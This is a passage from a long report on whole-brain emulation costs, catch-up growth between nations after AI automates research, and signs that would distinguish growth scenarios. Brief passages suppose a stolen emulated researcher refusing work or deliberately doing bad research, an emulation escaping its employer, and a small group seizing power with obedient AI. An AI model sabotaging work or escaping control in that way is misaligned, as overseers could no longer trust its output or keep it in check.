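| Human | 86 billion | 1.2 million | 1 mm³, mostly unchecked |

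A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, but 30 million times the volume. Volume matters more for scanning, because a microscope has to image all the tissue, including the long fibres between cells.

### Scanning

Work on the fruit fly shows how quickly scanning can improve. In 2018, tracing one fly neuron through the microscope images took a person about 11 hours. For the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, which came out in 2024, software did most of the tracing and people spent about 19 minutes per neuron correcting it. Researchers have since mapped a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has about 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings.

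The largest mouse sample is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, and software has detected 523 million synapses in it. But by January 2025 people had checked only about 1,700 of its axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. In a similar sample of human cortex, they had fully checked 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

Schons's 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, which accompanies the survey, cites a 2023 estimate by the British research charity Wellcome Trust for a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million, and human checking would cost another $7–21 billion. The first two rows below scale these figures up to a human brain, assuming a mouse brain volume of 500 mm³.

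| Step | One cubic millimetre | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 10 weeks on one microscope, $0.4–0.6 million | 240,000 microscope-years, $480–720 billion |
| Human checking | $14–42 million | $17–50 trillion |
| Expansion microscopy, as demonstrated | 9 months on one microscope | 890,000 microscope-years |
| Expansion microscopy with much faster optics | 5 days on one microscope | 16,000 microscope-years |

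Expansion microscopy embeds tissue in a gel that swells until even synapses are large enough to see with a light microscope. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Tavakoli and colleagues (2025) enlarged mouse cortex 16-fold and imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, in enough detail to trace every neuron. That is slower than electron microscopy, but another light microscope already collects data about 56 times as fast. Its images are too coarse to trace every neuron, so the last row of the table assumes engineers can combine its speed with the finer detail. Such microscopes now cost $175,000–250,000 each, so 16,000 of them, enough to scan a human brain in a year, would cost about $3–4 billion. Preparing the tissue and storing the images would cost extra.

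X-rays can image thicker pieces of tissue, which would reduce slicing. In 2023 Bosch and colleagues resolved individual synapses with X-rays, but they had to freeze the sample and embed it in special resins. X-ray images of whole mouse brains show cells but not synapses.

Checking would still cost far more than imaging unless it is automated. Schons credits Google's PATHFINDER program with cutting the human work about 80-fold, so that one person can check roughly 67,200 cubic microns an hour. At that rate, a cubic millimetre would still take 15,000 hours and a human brain 18 billion. The nonprofit E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to trace by giving each one its own combination of coloured proteins. Schons thinks such advances could bring a mouse diagram down to about $100 million and five years, though elsewhere in the essay he puts the first one in the low hundreds of millions. He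 multiplies the $100 million by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for the first human diagram at today's equipment prices.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, and 40 years later they still can't predict most of its behaviour from it. An electron microscope shows where two neurons meet and roughly how large the contact is, but little of the chemistry that determines how strongly one neuron affects the other, how quickly the effect fades, or how the connection changes with use. It also often misses gap junctions, through which current passes directly between cells.

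Neurons can also communicate outside their wiring, by releasing small molecules called neuropeptides that can drift to cells they don't touch. Randi and colleagues (2023) activated worm neurons one at a time with light and watched how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often differed from what the anatomy predicted because of this kind of communication.

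The same experiment on every pair of neurons in a fly would require about 20 billion measurements. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) propose measuring only the pairs that share a synapse, about one in 10,000, or around two million. They assume that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, which the worm results give some reason to doubt.

Researchers can learn a lot from a circuit's wiring when they know its purpose. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a model of the fly's visual system from its wiring diagram and adjusted the unknown properties of each cell type until the model could detect motion. Its neurons then responded to moving images much as the real ones do, although the researchers hadn't fitted the model to recordings of neurons. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) used the wiring of about 3,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish to predict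 how groups of neurons respond to eye position, and the predictions matched recordings from 20 other fish.

Neither method would give the properties of a whole brain, because nobody knows what most circuits in a human cortex are for. Recordings could fill the gap, but no one has recorded even 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The best attempts have captured about half of a worm's neurons and 80% of a zebrafish larva's. The most recorded in a mouse is about a million of its 70 million neurons, sampled twice a second, which is too slow to catch individual signals. Light scatters in brain tissue, which limits such imaging to about the top millimetre. For mammals, researchers will therefore have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, an approach that Schons calls speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

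Learning is probably the hardest thing to emulate. Detailed scanning destroys the tissue, so nobody can scan a synapse, let the animal learn for a week, and scan the same synapse again. Sleep, stress and common drugs all affect memory through chemistry that current models mostly omit. A small error in the learning rules might not show in the first few minutes but could change an emulated scientist's memory or personality over months. An emulation with no learning rules couldn't do research, because it would forget each result.

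### How large the models are and what they were tested on

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 GPUs, the chips also used for AI. Schons describes the simulation as the closest thing so far to a true model of a human brain. Five minutes of brain activity took ten hours to compute. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which is far too coarse to show single neurons, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. Zanichelli and colleagues regard simulations of this size as feasibility tests. They show that computers can handle as many neurons as a human brain has, but they don't copy any actual person's brain.

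Researchers have tested smaller models more strictly. The Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex in great detail and reproduced the timing of responses to whisker movements. It had no wiring diagram, so its software connected neurons wherever their branches came close and then removed the excess connections. Many combinations of settings can produce similar activity, so matching recordings is weak evidence that a model's settings are right. For example, a model of mouse visual cortex (Billeh and colleagues, 2020) matched recorded firing rates and preferences for direction, but a later study found that the flow of current through its layers disagreed with recordings, and researchers had to change the connections.

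The most convincing results come from the fly. Shiu and colleagues (2024) modelled more than 127,000 neurons using the measured wiring and a simple rule for when each neuron fires. They adjusted one number, the overall strength of a synapse, so that sugar on the taste neurons would produce the right response in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart. The model got 91% of 164 predictions right, including which neurons real flies need for feeding and grooming. Philip Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 survey, but the tests used living flies.

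That success covers a narrow range of behaviour. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas a real brain is always active. The model also leaves out gap junctions and learning. BAAIWorm, the most advanced worm model, has a simulated body and crawls towards food in a realistic zigzag. But it includes only 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, and its makers chose the synapse strengths to reproduce recorded activity.

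Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest model neurons would take about 20,000 modern GPUs, and the simulation might still run slowly because the chips spend most of their time moving data. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost $40,000 an hour, or $80 million for a 2,000-hour working year. By comparison, Aschenbrenner's rough estimate for an hour of an AI researcher's thought was 18 cents. The calculation rate Schons assumes falls between those for levels 4 and 5 of the 2008 roadmap, and the full detail of level 5 would take about 1,000 times as much computing. Large AI companies already own enough chips for the simple version, so scanning or neuroscience now looks more likely than computing power to be the last requirement met, which would make a sudden start more likely.

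### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

The startup Eon Systems says it has connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and that the fly shows several behaviours in a physics simulator. The company plans to emulate a mouse within two years.

The brain model is based on the one by Shiu and colleagues, so it rests on the same evidence and probably has many of the same gaps. The link between brain and body was new, and Eon hadn't released it when The Decoder reported the claim. The link matters because other teams have used machine learning to make virtual flies walk and fly without any copied brain. If Eon's virtual body contains such a controller, the brain model may only determine when the fly walks, while the controller moves its legs. The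 fly in the demonstration would look the same whether the brain model or the controller was moving its legs.

The release of the male fly's wiring diagram prompted many similar demonstrations in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that programmers made it play Doom and Super Mario 64. The headline credits Google, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, credits the Janelia research campus, with some help from Google on computing and tracing. He looked for the code behind the demonstrations and found that most don't include a full loop from the senses to movement. The maker of a fly that plays Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, said that it had been trained too heavily on one song, couldn't play others, and made little use of what it saw.

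Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly. To help assess claims that someone has, researchers could shuffle the connections at random as a control, repeat the training, and see whether the game still works. If it does, the fly's wiring contributed little.

### Which will come first?

Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a zebrafish larva could arrive in three to eight years for about $100 million. If that works, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and the first human emulation in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these guesses optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human. His budget also assumes that equipment gets much cheaper, since he estimates that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost $100 billion at today's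 prices.

He also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. Like the simulated baby, a generic emulation would need an education before it could do research, which removes much of the reason for preferring it to AI.

Comparable AI will probably come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow two decades for AI to match human research effort, and even that period would end before or around the earliest date Schons gives for a human emulation. Emulation would come first only if AI progress stalled for decades while emulation research continued at its present pace, or if governments funded emulation on the scale that companies now fund AI.

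A memo that circulated in 2026 goes further, arguing that emulation would arrive too late and cost too much to matter during the transition. Its author expects AI that can do most human work within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. By the time emulation arrived, better AI would already be doing the research for a tiny fraction of the price. Emulations might still be worth having for people who want a particular person's values or judgement rather than just the work.

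### If AI sped up the neuroscience

Emulation could still follow soon after such AI. The memo's author imagines a very capable AI that traces neurons almost for free and designs every experiment. Some steps would still be slow. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before anyone can study how they learn. Preparing a brain for scanning takes several weeks, and a careful project would emulate a mouse before it destroyed a human brain. The author estimates a total of about six months if everything works the first time, but more realistically over a year.

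Schons doubts that AI's gains in separate steps would multiply across the whole process. Dozens of steps depend on one another, much of the skill is practical knowledge that takes years of lab work to acquire, and new observations could make the task larger. For example, researchers might discover that they need to label hundreds of kinds of molecule in each neuron rather than a few.

Much of this disagreement is about how many measurements researchers would need to learn how neurons change over time. The memo estimates that a million laboratory measurements would cost about $100 million and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion. If each type of neuron follows its own rule regardless of its surroundings, a million might be enough. If the rules depend on which cells are nearby and which hormones are present, even 100 million might not be enough, and researchers would have to repeat the slow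 steps many times.

### If a halt to AI left time for emulation

Some people concerned about AI risk hope that governments will halt AI development for long enough to develop emulations, which would at least start with human values. A halt that began now would have to last more than 20 years on Schons's timetable. If it began once AI could run most of the research, a year or two might be enough, but governments would then have to let that AI work on brains while stopping it from improving itself. Limits on large computing clusters could also hinder this work, since even a simple human emulation needs thousands of the same chips.

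The memo uses this scenario to estimate the value of investing early. It supposes that $100 million spent before advanced AI arrives would bring emulation forward by only 0.3 months, because the AI would redo most of the earlier work better. If emulation takes 12 months and the halt has a one in 12 chance of collapsing each month, the halt lasts long enough about 37% of the time. Finishing 0.3 months sooner raises that chance by 0.9 percentage points. This is the most favourable case, because a shorter halt would usually collapse before emulation was ready and a longer one would usually last anyway. The memo therefore uses 0.3 points as a more typical figure.

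The author then gives a 1% chance that such a halt happens and emulations are useful, and assumes that having them in time would reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplied together, these numbers mean that the $100 million would lower the overall risk by three in a million. The memo concludes that a large early investment probably isn't worthwhile for this purpose, though $10 million might be. Another worry is that brain research would speed up AI by giving its developers ideas, and the memo estimates that $100 million would bring advanced AI forward by about a day.

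Most of these inputs are guesses, and the 1% chance of a halt matters most. Someone who thought a halt ten times as likely would value the investment ten times as highly. The 0.3 months is also questionable, because it assumes that AI can finish the job in about a year. If Schons is right that the biology is hard to speed up that much, years of early work on flies and mice could save far more than a few days. But the halt would also have to last much longer for emulation to arrive in time.

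## Would followers still catch up with the leader?

The first country to automate research, with AI or emulations, would start with a lead. Other countries would probably get the resulting technology eventually. But the faster the leader's economy grew, the further behind a given delay would leave them, so they would catch up only if the delay shrank.

### Why leads have tended to shrink

A follower already knows what works, so it can skip most of the failed attempts that the leader had to pay for. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's announcement included a graph of the model's performance against the computing power it used to answer, and even that graph made similar systems much easier to reproduce. The developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 copied American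 training techniques and improved on them.

Knowledge also travels with people and goods. An engineer who changes employers brings her experience with her, and a company that buys a rival's robot can take it apart to see how it works. Britain tried to keep its machines and skilled workers at home during the Industrial Revolution, but failed.

Countries that copy well can grow much faster than the leader. Harford (2025) points out in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that China, Japan and South Korea all grew at around 7% a year for long stretches while they were catching up. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the leader's income would catch up in about 48 years if the leader grew at 2%.

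### Inventing the same thing twice

A follower that can't copy an invention may still come up with it independently. *Convergence*, a chapter of Kevin Kelly's book *What Technology Wants*, collects evidence for this. Alexander Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone on the same day in 1876. Two German physicists working in Paris invented a transistor two months after Bell Labs did.

Surveys suggest that such stories are common, rather than a few coincidences picked from millions of inventions. In 1974, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,718 American academic scientists whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result, and 62% said yes. The psychologist Dean Simonton collected 1,546 cases of multiple discovery and counted how many involved two people, three people and so on. The counts followed the pattern of rare chance events, as they would if many people could make each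 discovery.

The delay between rival inventors is often short. Adam Jaffe studied patent disputes over nearly simultaneous inventions and found that in 70% of them, both sides could prove they had a working model within a year of each other. The share is lower for inventions in general, since people who finish many years apart have less reason to dispute who was first.

A rival that independently finds the leader's idea may still lack the factories, money or judgement to use it. The best test comes from the Second World War, when secrecy kept teams of nuclear scientists apart. Six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each found the formula for the critical mass a chain reaction needs, but only two used it in their experiments, and only one of those built a bomb.

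Independent discovery also keeps rivals close only if they work at similar speeds. Suppose two countries are equally advanced and work at the same speed, and then one automates research and becomes ten times as fast. A discovery that would have taken either country ten years now takes the leader one, so the follower makes it nine years later. The leader completes the next ten years' worth of discoveries after two years, and the follower after 20.

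### What incomes show

In 1992, the economists Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin reported that poorer American states had been closing the gap with richer ones by about 2% a year. At that rate, a gap halves in 35 years. Countries showed a similar pattern only after the economists adjusted for differences such as schooling and government spending. A country with bad schools and a wasteful government might therefore never catch up.

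Michael Kremer, whose model linked technology to population, revisited the question with Jack Willis and Yang You in *Converging to Convergence* (2021). With 25 more years of data, they found a trend towards catch-up since 1990. Since 2000, poorer countries have on average grown faster than richer ones, even without adjusting for other differences between them. But part of the reason is that growth in the richest countries slowed down, whereas automated research would speed it up.

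The main exception to catching up began around 1800. Income per person in Britain was then about five times as high as in Mali, and today it is about 25 times as high, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). A difference of only about 0.7 percentage points in average annual growth was enough to widen the gap this much. The last big acceleration of growth therefore left many countries further behind for two centuries, even though its inventions eventually reached them.

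One explanation is that a technology can arrive in a country without many people using it. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) summarises a study by Diego Comin and Marti Mestieri of 25 technologies in 139 countries. New technologies now reach poor countries much sooner than they used to. The slowest countries got the internet only about six years after the fastest. But non-Western countries on average use technologies only 47% as intensively as Western countries, and this difference has grown over the past two centuries. Comin and Mestieri attribute most of the divergence in incomes since the mid-1800s to this difference.

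### The same delay at faster growth

Even if the delay stays the same, faster growth widens the gap in output. The table shows the leader's output as a multiple of a follower's, assuming the follower reaches each level of output a fixed time after the leader.

| Growth per year | Four months behind | One year behind | Ten years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.2 |
| 7% | 1.02 | 1.07 | 2.0 |
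| 18% | 1.06 | 1.18 | 5.2 |
| 30% | 1.09 | 1.30 | 14 |
| 100% | 1.26 | 2 | 1,024 |

If a follower is ten years behind the leader, the gap between them is barely noticeable at 2% annual growth, but at 30% it is as large as the gap between a rich country and a poor one. To stay within a factor of 1.2 of the leader at 30% growth, the follower would have to cut its delay from ten years to about eight months.

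These gaps last only as long as the fast growth does. If the leader's growth falls back to 2%, a follower that is still ten years behind keeps growing at 30% for another ten years, and the gap shrinks back to 1.2. A speed-up that later fades would therefore widen the gap only temporarily, provided the follower eventually gets everything the leader had.

### Ten years late to AI

Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving to help poorer countries grow, built a model of what such a delay would mean after AI. In the model, companies give a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes cheaper than a worker. Machines get cheaper everywhere, but poor countries start at a disadvantage because their workers earn less, so replacing them saves less. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces earns $65,000, but loses money in Lilongwe,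 where the worker earns $2,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest and often lack reliable electricity.

The delay depends on the size of this disadvantage and on how fast machines get cheaper:

delay = halving time of machine costs × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If machines cost ten times as much relative to labour in the poor country as in the rich one, and their cost halves every three years, they become worth buying in the poor country about ten years later. This matches Latham-Proença's central estimate, which he bases mainly on Comin and Mestieri's data. He takes the delays of six to eight years for computers and mobile phones and adds a few years because poor countries use new technology less intensively.

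In his central scenario, machines take over all tasks in the leading economies within 15 years, and growth there rises from 2% to 18% a year. He counts China among the leaders. Other developing countries get the same boost ten years later. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. The table shows the incomes that follow from his numbers.

| Path for developing countries | Income per person after 25 years |
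|---|---|
| No boost from AI | $7,800 |
| Boost arrives ten years late | $22,000 |
| Boost arrives immediately | $108,000 |

People in these countries start at about $4,200, so even the delayed boost leaves them about five times as rich as they are now and almost three times as rich as they would be without AI. They would still fall much further behind the leading economies. If the leaders were ten times as rich as these countries at the start, they would be about 44 times as rich by the end. Latham-Proença concludes from the middle and last rows that helping poor countries adopt AI sooner would be extremely valuable, since cutting the delay by a single year would raise incomes at the end of the period by about 17%.

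The result depends most on how much work machines can do. If they take over only half of the tasks people do now, growth reaches 7.7% instead of 18%, and the delay costs developing countries about 43% of their income rather than 80%. The 18% also comes from someone else's model, in which people invest more than half of the economy's output. If AI could do only office work, poorer countries might gain an advantage, because they have many young workers who could do physical jobs for the rest of the world. Latham-Proença accepts that his argument would then matter much less.

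The assumption of a constant delay is also questionable. By his own formula, if AI made machine costs halve every 18 months instead of every three years, the delay would fall to five years. The leading economies would also automate twice as fast, but the final gap would be a factor of 2.2 instead of five. A faster fall in machine costs therefore helps followers in this model, unless it also raises the final growth rate.

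Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, thinks the model is too optimistic. Many poor countries never finished adopting electricity or computers, so they didn't follow the leader's path 10 or 20 years late. The few countries that did catch up began by exporting goods made by low-paid workers and reinvested the profits. If robots in rich countries make those goods more cheaply, poor countries can no longer catch up that way. Latham-Proença concedes that the boost to poor countries might end up smaller, as well as coming later. The gap would then keep widening after the 25 years, whereas in his central scenario it stops growing.

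### When one gap widens another

Latham-Proença assumes a delay and calculates its effect. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, asks when a lead closes by itself and when it grows. He tracks the gap between two rival blocs in the quality of their AI and in how widely they use it. A lead in either one adds to the other, because a bloc that uses AI more learns more about improving it, and better AI is worth using more widely.

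In the simplest case, chips are plentiful and investment adjusts quickly. Let x be the gap in technology and z the gap in deployment, meaning how widely the blocs use AI. Both are logarithms, so a value of zero means that the blocs are level. Suppose that copying closes the technology gap at a rate of 0.1 a year and the deployment gap at 0.2:

dx/dt = az − 0.1x

dz/dt = bx − 0.2z

Here a is how strongly a lead in deployment widens the technology gap, and b is how strongly a lead in technology widens the deployment gap. If the deployment gap stays at z, the technology gap settles at x = 10az, where the two terms in the first equation cancel. By the second equation, a technology gap of that size can support a deployment gap of 5bx, or 50abz. If 50ab is less than 1, this is smaller than z, so both gaps shrink. They grow if 50ab is more than 1. The dividing line is ab = 0.02, which is 0.1 times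 0.2.

If a and b are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps eventually halve about every 18 years. If both are 0.2, the product is 0.04 and the gaps double about every 12 years. Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling one squares the leader's advantage. A bloc that is twice as advanced becomes four times as advanced after 12 years and 16 times after 25. This can happen even if neither bloc has AI that improves itself. Copying continues throughout, but it closes the gaps more slowly than they widen each other.

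A shortage of chips slows the leader down, but the follower still doesn't always catch up. The leader can spend its higher income on more chips, use more AI, learn from it and earn even more. Suppose the technology gap again closes at 0.1 a year, the chip gap closes at 0.2 a year, and each unit of income gap adds 0.1 a year to the chip gap. The leader then pulls away if a is above 0.1.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen numbers. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. The results across all these cases after 20 simulated years were as follows.

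| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Gaps tend to close | 21% |
| Gaps tend to grow, but the leader's income is less than 100 times the follower's | 28% |
| The leader's income is at least 100 times the follower's | 51% |

In the middle group, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start hardly changed how often the gaps closed, but it made extreme gaps more common. With fast investment, the share of 100-fold gaps rose from 46% after a three-month head start to 62% after a two-year one.

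These shares are weak evidence of how likely each outcome is, because they depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew his numbers. The most important number is the effect of a technology gap on its own growth. He drew it from a range of −0.30, where copying closes the gap quickly, to +0.50, where the gap widens by itself because better AI builds better AI. Every value in that range was equally likely, so about five-eighths of the simulations began with a gap that widens by itself. The upper limit depends on the assumption that a quarter of the leader's extra speed in software research would remain unavailable to the follower.

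Of the 2,024 simulations with a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had technology that feeds its own growth. About 1,500 simulations must have lacked that feature, and only 82 of those reached a 100-fold gap. In this model, an extreme lead nearly always requires self-sustaining acceleration that the follower can't copy fast enough.

Whether technology is self-feeding also determines how much a follower can do to limit the leader's advantage. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader is five times as rich, for example by restricting the leader's access to chips and supply chains. A medium-strength package of such measures prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the cases without self-feeding technology, but in only 6% of the cases with it.

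Several of the model's assumptions favour the leader: AI can replace every worker, it always does what its owners want, and the blocs don't trade goods. Copying also narrows the gap at a fixed proportional rate in the model, although a follower that is far behind has more to copy and might close the gap proportionally faster. Sytsma notes that if the model included this effect, some gaps that now grow without limit would stop at a very large but finite size.

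### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

In Forethought's piece on outgrowing the world, Tom Davidson asks what happens if larger economies grow faster because they can turn more output into more AI workers and robots. Suppose two separate economies produce 60 and 40 units, and their growth rates start at 6% and 4%, each rising in proportion to its own economy's output. After 15 years they produce 600 and 100 units, so the larger one's share of their combined output has risen from 60% to 86%, and a year later it is 93%.

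Trade changes this calculation, because the countries that the leader left behind would grow as one large economy if they traded freely with one another. A country could therefore outgrow the rest only if it produced more than half of the world's output. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (A share of a quarter can't rise eightfold, but the ratio of American output to everyone else's could, from 1:3 to 8:3.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

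No country can make everything it needs, and the supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But if output were doubling every year, the leader would recover in less than two years, and it might consider lasting dominance well worth the loss.

Davidson finds the objection from copying much stronger. An American company with brilliant AI but few factories would earn the most by working with people who have factories. Its AI might show German workers how to build robots with German machines, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. Competing AI companies would all want such work. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid its own companies from making very profitable deals, and customers might then turn to Chinese AI.

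Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is that a group of allies extends today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. Another possibility is that a small group seizes power and uses obedient AI to block trade.

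He also considers a way for a country to pull ahead that doesn't depend on growing faster. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took control of resources in space could become far larger than all the others. But this would strengthen an existing lead rather than create one, unless a modest advantage on Earth were enough to claim most of those resources.

### Four months behind

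So far, AI itself has spread quickly. Some developers publish a model's parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months.

That is a very short lead by historical standards, and it is evidence that a company can't easily keep its methods to itself. The lag has also stayed short while AI has been improving quickly, so fast progress doesn't automatically lengthen it. However, the true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. On Epoch AI's test of whether models understand how to assemble furniture, the lag was about seven months.

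A follower only a few months behind can also be considerably less capable than the leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on an index of difficult tests. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model scored 60. On a different index, Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points. Cunningham and colleagues found that doubling the computing power used for training adds 4.5 points. At that rate, followers would need about 3.4 times as much training computing power to close the 8-point gap without better methods.

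It is also unclear whether the lag would stay at four months once AI did the research. Followers learn partly from the leader's products, by training their own models on a closed model's answers and by seeing which abilities are possible. A company that kept its best system for its own research would deny them both advantages. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one reader argues that leaks and spying would also fall sharply, because human employees would no longer know the secrets. He thinks it would be easier to stop AI systems from leaking than to silence a whole industry's employees.

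That assumes the company can rely on its AI systems and protect their files. A thief who copies an automated researcher gets everything it knows and can run it on as many chips as he has, whereas an engineer persuaded to defect brings only one person's knowledge. So theft might become rarer but far more damaging, and access to chips would then matter more than access to ideas.

### Would emulations be easier to copy?

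An emulation is also a file, but probably a much larger one. In Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, a level 5 emulation needs about 10,000 terabytes of memory. Copying that much over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about three months, which gives the owner time to notice the theft. Copying an AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take 13 minutes. Once engineers learned which details of the brain they could leave out, emulations would become smaller and easier to steal.

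A rival also couldn't reproduce an emulated scientist by training an AI model on her answers, because the model would lack whatever she left out of them. The rival would need the emulation file or a scan of her brain.

But it might not need that particular scientist. Every large country has brilliant researchers, and some of them might agree to a scan. The leader's secret would be how to turn a scan into a working mind. If neuroscientists around the world had published most of that knowledge, as they publish their work today, other countries could soon make emulations too. But if scanners were the last technology to be developed, the leader could keep its advantage until others could build them.

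Emulations would also have human reasons to change sides. An emulated engineer might resent working for almost nothing, miss her family or disagree with her government, and a rival could offer her something better. If she escaped, she would take her skills with her, as the mechanics who left Britain did, but the rival could also copy her a million times. An employer could reduce this risk by running only short-lived copies without outside contact. A stolen emulation, however, might stay loyal to its original owner and refuse to work or deliberately do bad research.

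## What observations would tell the scenarios apart?

When a leader pulls further ahead, its technology may be growing faster, or its followers may be copying it more slowly. Similarly, a rising growth rate could come from AI that improves itself, from a speed-up that will soon level off, or from investors who pay for more chips every year.

### What each scenario predicts

| Scenario | What would probably appear first | What would count against it |
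|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | AI and the economy improve at their usual rates, after allowing for spending | Doublings of AI software keep getting shorter although research inputs grow no faster |
| One-off speed-up | Growth rises as AI takes over research tasks, then levels off | Growth keeps rising long after AI has taken over those tasks |
| Self-sustaining acceleration within AI | Software doublings get shorter on the same chips, while economic output hardly changes | Doublings get longer once a company stops adding chips and staff |
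| Self-sustaining acceleration that spreads | The same, followed by faster laboratory work, chip production and construction | Physical steps take as long as before, and nobody finds a way around them |
| Emulation-led jump | An emulated animal remembers what the original had learned, and the cost of running it falls quickly | Emulated animals can't learn, or AI does the same work for far less |
| Acceleration with convergence | Followers' delay in months shrinks faster than growth speeds up | The delay stays the same or gets longer |
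| Acceleration with divergence | The leader's advantages in capability, use of AI and hardware all grow together | Followers match each new system sooner than the last |

The most specific prediction is for AI-led acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* averages estimates from three areas of AI research and calculates what would happen if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. The first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months, and after 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start. If a company fully automated its research and its doublings then took 4.5, 4.5 and 5 months, that would be evidence against this version of the scenario. A slower version might still be correct, because the ranges of the estimates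 for two of the three areas extend well below the threshold for acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues explain that acceleration might stay within AI because the feedback loop needs only the "narrow" abilities that improve algorithms, which may not carry over to the "broad" abilities that raise economic output. If each year software progress doubles in speed but the share that helps with other work halves, progress in other work never speeds up. They expect narrow acceleration to come first, in fields such as programming, mathematics and games, where software can check the results. Fast progress on coding tests and slow economic growth could therefore both be signs of the same scenario.

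For emulation, the most informative observation would be software that inferred each neuron's properties using only images of an animal's sliced brain, then correctly predicted how the animal had behaved. This would be stronger evidence of an approaching jump in growth than another large wiring diagram. Anders Sandberg said in 2023 that nobody could yet turn such images into something a computer can run (Hear This Idea podcast, *Anders Sandberg on Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures*).

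### Why early data fit several scenarios

With p = 1.5, growth that starts at 5% a year reaches only 6.7% after ten years. Exact measurements of both rates and of the total improvement in between would be enough to work out p. But if each rate might be wrong by one percentage point, the data would fit any p from 0.9 to 2.1, which includes fading, steady and explosive growth. After 30 years, when growth has reached 20% and the asymptote is only ten years away, errors of the same size would still leave p anywhere between 1.4 and 1.6.

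A one-off speed-up looks the same as self-sustaining acceleration while growth is still rising to its new level. If AI takes over research within three years and makes it ten times as fast, growth climbs from 5% to 50% in those three years, whether or not it keeps rising afterwards. Ord considers a path like this plausible.

Ord also gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would stay finite at every date, though anyone who considered only the equation dA/dt = kA^p would conclude that it would reach infinity by some date. Ord argues that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no limited stretch of data can confirm or rule out singular growth, because growth could later become much faster or slower.

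He still treats a measured p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He would also want evidence on whether p is rising and how far generation times can fall. Generation times can't be inferred from doubling times. A loop that doubles capability in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two seconds, but the first can compound its gains twice as often.

Many decisions don't depend on whether growth is singular. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year. A government with a five-year plan needs to know how fast AI will improve in those five years, and the scenarios may differ on that long before anyone can tell how growth will eventually end.

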